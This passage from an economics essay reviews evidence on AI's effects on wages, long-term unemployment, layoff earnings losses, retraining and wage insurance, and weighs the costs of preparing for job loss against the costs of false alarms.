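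The wage survey's figures for each year combine about three years of responses, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics discourages using them to track changes over time. Edlich and Slok acknowledge that they could match only 321 of about 800 occupations, that they have usage data from only one AI company, and that the labor market was still recovering from the pandemic. They also advise caution about their most alarming number, a 24.3% decline for service workers, because it comes from a small sample.

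They interpret the result as companies keeping AI's productivity gains by holding down pay, but they have no data on those companies' productivity or profits. Pay would also lag if customers wanted less of what these workers do. It's unclear whether Apollo's interests as an investor favor the paper's conclusion. In May, Slok had made an argument similar to George's, so the paper isn't obviously salesmanship, but a finding that companies can keep the gains from AI is welcome news to company owners.

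### Better evidence that exposed jobs pay less

A more careful study, *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026), reaches a similar conclusion. The economists, based in Spain and France, used the same government survey but compared occupations within the same industry and year, so a slump in finance would not look like an effect of AI. They also adjusted for changes in the government's job categories and for how easily people can do each job from home.

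They ranked jobs in office-based industries by exposure to AI and compared those at the 90th percentile with those at the 10th. By 2025, median hourly pay had fallen by 4.9% in the more exposed jobs relative to the less exposed ones, again with no detectable change in employment. The two groups had followed similar paths before 2022. A large database of online résumés and job advertisements responds faster because it covers new positions. In that database, advertised pay had fallen by 8.7% and starting pay by 10.8% by mid-2026.

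Junior positions declined the most, by about 7.5%, compared with 3.2% for mid-level positions and no clear change for senior ones. The decline also affected junior workers over 40, so age alone does not explain it. A 45-year-old who takes a junior job after a layoff is in much the same situation as a graduate.

Azar and colleagues also found evidence that exposed workers have lost bargaining power. Their direct moves between jobs fell by 2.8 percentage points, more than a quarter of the earlier rate, while moves into lasting joblessness did not change. Across the whole sample, 1% higher pay reduced departures by about 2.3%, but exposed workers' decisions to leave became less sensitive to pay. This means an employer can pay them less without losing as many of them as before.

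A standard formula gives a rough idea of what this is worth:

gap between what a worker produces and her pay, as a share of pay = 1 / (2 × response of departures to pay)

With a response of 2.27, the gap is 22% of the wage, so a worker who produces $40 an hour earns about $32.80. If the response fell to 1.8, a number I made up for illustration, the gap would be 28% and she would earn $31.30. She would lose $1.50 an hour without becoming less productive. Azar and colleagues treat such figures as an indication of employers' power rather than a measurement of it, because the formula ignores factors such as unions and company pay scales.

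Their study still has weaknesses. Much of the starting pay in the database is estimated from other sources. The gap in the government data was larger in 2024, at 6.7%, than in 2025, which is odd if growing use of AI caused it. The results also conflict with the ADP payroll records, in which employment adjusted much more than base pay. New hires may be getting worse offers while existing staff keep their salaries, but that doesn't explain the whole difference.

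### Evidence that exposed workers gain

George claims the opposite, that AI exposure "seems to be driving above-trend wage-growth", especially in computer systems design, though he concedes that the gains may be narrow for now. Pay in systems design could well be growing quickly, because companies are competing for people who can build AI products. But average pay in an industry also rises when firms stop hiring juniors, which may have happened at travel agencies. Azar and colleagues checked whether changes in the workforce explained their own result and found they did not.

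Other research gives George some support. *Labor, Despite AI* (Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues) finds that workers exposed to AI gain on average relative to others, particularly in occupations where firms develop AI themselves instead of buying it. *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert Drowns, 2025) finds a small positive link between AI and wages. It also finds that people in well-paid jobs are more likely to encounter AI, so the link is weak evidence about AI's effect. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* warns that most studies linking exposure to employment cannot separate AI from everything else affecting the economy, and wage studies have the same problem.

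I think the evidence for a modest relative decline is now better than the evidence for a general rise, mainly because of Azar and colleagues' work. A relative decline of 5% is bad for a junior analyst, but it would create an underclass only if it continued for many years or if the people affected could never recover.

### Long-term unemployment

"Permanent" is the more frightening half of the phrase. The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) counts people who have been looking for work for at least 27 weeks. In September they made up 1.1% of the labor force (roughly 1.9 million people). Their share has stayed between 1.0% and 1.2% since August 2025, so the group has not grown much lately.

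But their share of all unemployed people has been rising since early 2023, which normally happens only after a recession. Among unemployed mid-career workers with at least four years of college, 29% have been looking for more than six months, up from 22% in 2018 and 2019. If AI were replacing experienced office workers, one would expect it to affect this group.

But the share can also rise because fewer people are losing their jobs. Suppose a city has 100 unemployed people, and 22 have been looking for more than six months. If layoffs slow and the number of recently unemployed people falls from 78 to 54, the long-term share rises to 29%, though nobody is searching for longer. Berger reported in September that new unemployment claims had been below 200,000 for two weeks in a row and that layoffs were even lower than in the first half of the year. Fewer layoffs can't be the whole explanation,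 because the long-term unemployed also grew as a share of the labor force between mid-2024 and the summer of 2025.

### How long a layoff hurts

Lasting damage is more common among people who find new jobs. In 1993, Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan published a study of Pennsylvania workers who had spent at least six years with an employer before losing their jobs, many of them in the early 1980s. Even in the sixth year after a mass layoff, these workers earned about 25% less than similar people who had kept their jobs. The study included only people who earned something every year, so the loss mostly reflects lower pay, not permanent unemployment. The employment figures George uses would miss this loss, because a steelworker who became a security guard would still count as employed.

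Pennsylvania in the 1980s was an unusually bad place to lose a factory job, but later research found large losses elsewhere. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter calculated in 2011 that men who lost their jobs in a mass layoff after at least three years at a large employer lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of earnings over two decades if unemployment was below 6% at the time, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. For someone earning $60,000, those losses are $84,000 and $168,000. AI layoffs could cause the larger loss if many of them come during a recession, as Goldman's Joseph Briggs expects.

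Technology is also part of the reason the losses last. In 2023, Carter Braxton and Bledi Taska used job advertisements to measure how much the skills employers wanted in each occupation had changed. They attributed 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. New jobs in workers' old occupations required skills they lacked, often in software, so they moved to occupations where their existing skills were still useful but paid less. This is closer to what people fear from AI than the example of the steel mills is.

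Antoine Bertheau and colleagues found that workers in Italy, Spain and Portugal lost about three times as much in earnings after a layoff as workers in Denmark and Sweden. The countries differ in many ways, but the comparison suggests that the harm from losing a job depends on institutions as well as on the technology.

A permanent underclass would also pass its position on to its children, and the evidence on that is more hopeful. A Canadian study from 2008 found that the sons of men who lost their jobs when a firm closed went on to earn about 9% less than similar men. But Nathaniel Hilger studied records of millions of American layoffs and found only slight effects on whether children went to college and what they earned early in their careers. Children mostly recovered because they could get an education and find decent work. If AI weakens the link between education and good jobs, these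 findings will be a less reliable guide to the future.

### Does retraining work?

George says a16z is "proud to support" retraining. The results of American programs depend heavily on the kind of training. In the early 2010s, the Labor Department ran a large randomized trial of its main programs for adults and laid-off workers in 28 areas. Personal help from career counselors raised earnings, but adding access to money for training did not raise them further over the next 30 months.

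Programs that train people for specific local jobs have done much better. They work with employers, screen applicants and teach skills for a field such as health care or computer support. In several randomized trials, they raised earnings by roughly a tenth to a third. But they mostly serve low-paid workers who are moving up, and they turn many applicants away. For a 52-year-old claims adjuster who used to earn $75,000, an entry-level job in computer support would be a pay cut even after excellent training.

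A 2025 study by Benjamin Hyman and colleagues examined workers from AI-exposed occupations using records of 1.6 million spells of government-funded training. Exposed workers who trained did better than similar people who received only job-search help, but they gained about 25% less than other trainees. Those who trained for jobs that use a lot of AI gained less than those who chose more general training. Retraining is worth offering, but most of the gains came in years when employers were short of workers, so it seems to help less when jobs are scarce and people need it more.

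It also depends on someone knowing which skills will still be valuable in five years. A bookkeeper who spent 2022 learning to code made a sensible choice at the time, but started looking for work just as junior programming jobs were getting scarce.

### Wage insurance

Tawil writes that past American policy failed to effectively retrain or compensate workers who lost jobs to robots and foreign trade. He recommends that governments test applied training together with wage insurance, which pays people part of the difference when they take a lower-paying job. A worker who goes from $60,000 to $45,000 might receive half the $15,000 gap each year for two years. Unlike unemployment benefits, the payments start when she takes a job, so she has a reason to accept one sooner.

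The United States has tried this on a small scale. A program for workers who had lost jobs to foreign trade offered wage insurance from the age of 50, up to $10,000 over two years. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared people just above and just below the age limit. Those eligible went back to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. The researchers concluded that the program paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments. Congress let the wider program's authorization lapse in 2022, so it no longer accepts new groups of workers.

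A Canadian trial in the 1990s offered laid-off workers 75% of their lost earnings for up to two years if they found a full-time job within six months. Its results were less encouraging, with little lasting effect on employment. The American evidence concerns older workers hurt by trade, so Tawil is right to call for pilots rather than a national program.

Wage insurance would help with the losses that Jacobson and colleagues found, but two years of payments cover only part of a loss that lasts six years or more. It doesn't help graduates, who have no old salary to insure, or people who keep their jobs but get smaller raises. Neither wage insurance nor retraining gives anyone ownership of the machines. Someone who mainly fears what Trammell and Patel describe would look to taxes on capital or wider ownership of it, and George discusses neither.

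### The costs of being wrong

Lichtenberg argues that George says too little about what happens if he is wrong. Workers will find new jobs, as they have before, if the optimists are right. But if governments listen to the optimists and the optimists are wrong, millions of people will depend on a safety net and a training system that nobody designed for so many.

This is a good argument for preparing, but it does not justify every precaution. Preparing makes sense if

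probability of serious harm × harm that preparation prevents > cost of preparation

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a standby wage insurance program costs $4 billion and would prevent $100 billion of harm in a bad scenario. The program is worth having if the chance of that scenario is above 4%. If a law that keeps AI out of most offices costs $300 billion in lost output and would prevent $500 billion of harm, it makes sense only if the chance is above 60%. Someone who thinks George is probably right could therefore support the first policy and oppose the second.

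False alarms can do damage too. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. But employers are still hiring radiologists, as Acharya notes, and if medical schools had taken Hinton's advice, patients would now be waiting longer for their scans. False alarms also hurt a student who gives up on accounting because of a frightening headline, or a hospital that puts off buying useful software because politicians might ban it.

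The cheapest precautions are those that start only when needed, such as benefits that expand automatically when unemployment or long-term joblessness passes a set level. They cost little if the feared job losses don't happen. Tawil also recommends better data, which would help whichever side is right. But benefits triggered by unemployment wouldn't expand if people kept their jobs and lost pay, so the trigger would also need to include wages.

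If the alarm is justified, the country will probably also be much richer. Lichtenberg cites the Yale Budget Lab's observation that the productivity gains investors seem to expect would displace many millions of workers but also solve the federal debt crisis. The money to help those workers would exist, but the government might have trouble collecting it. About a third of federal revenue comes from payroll taxes, which bring in less as income moves from workers to owners.
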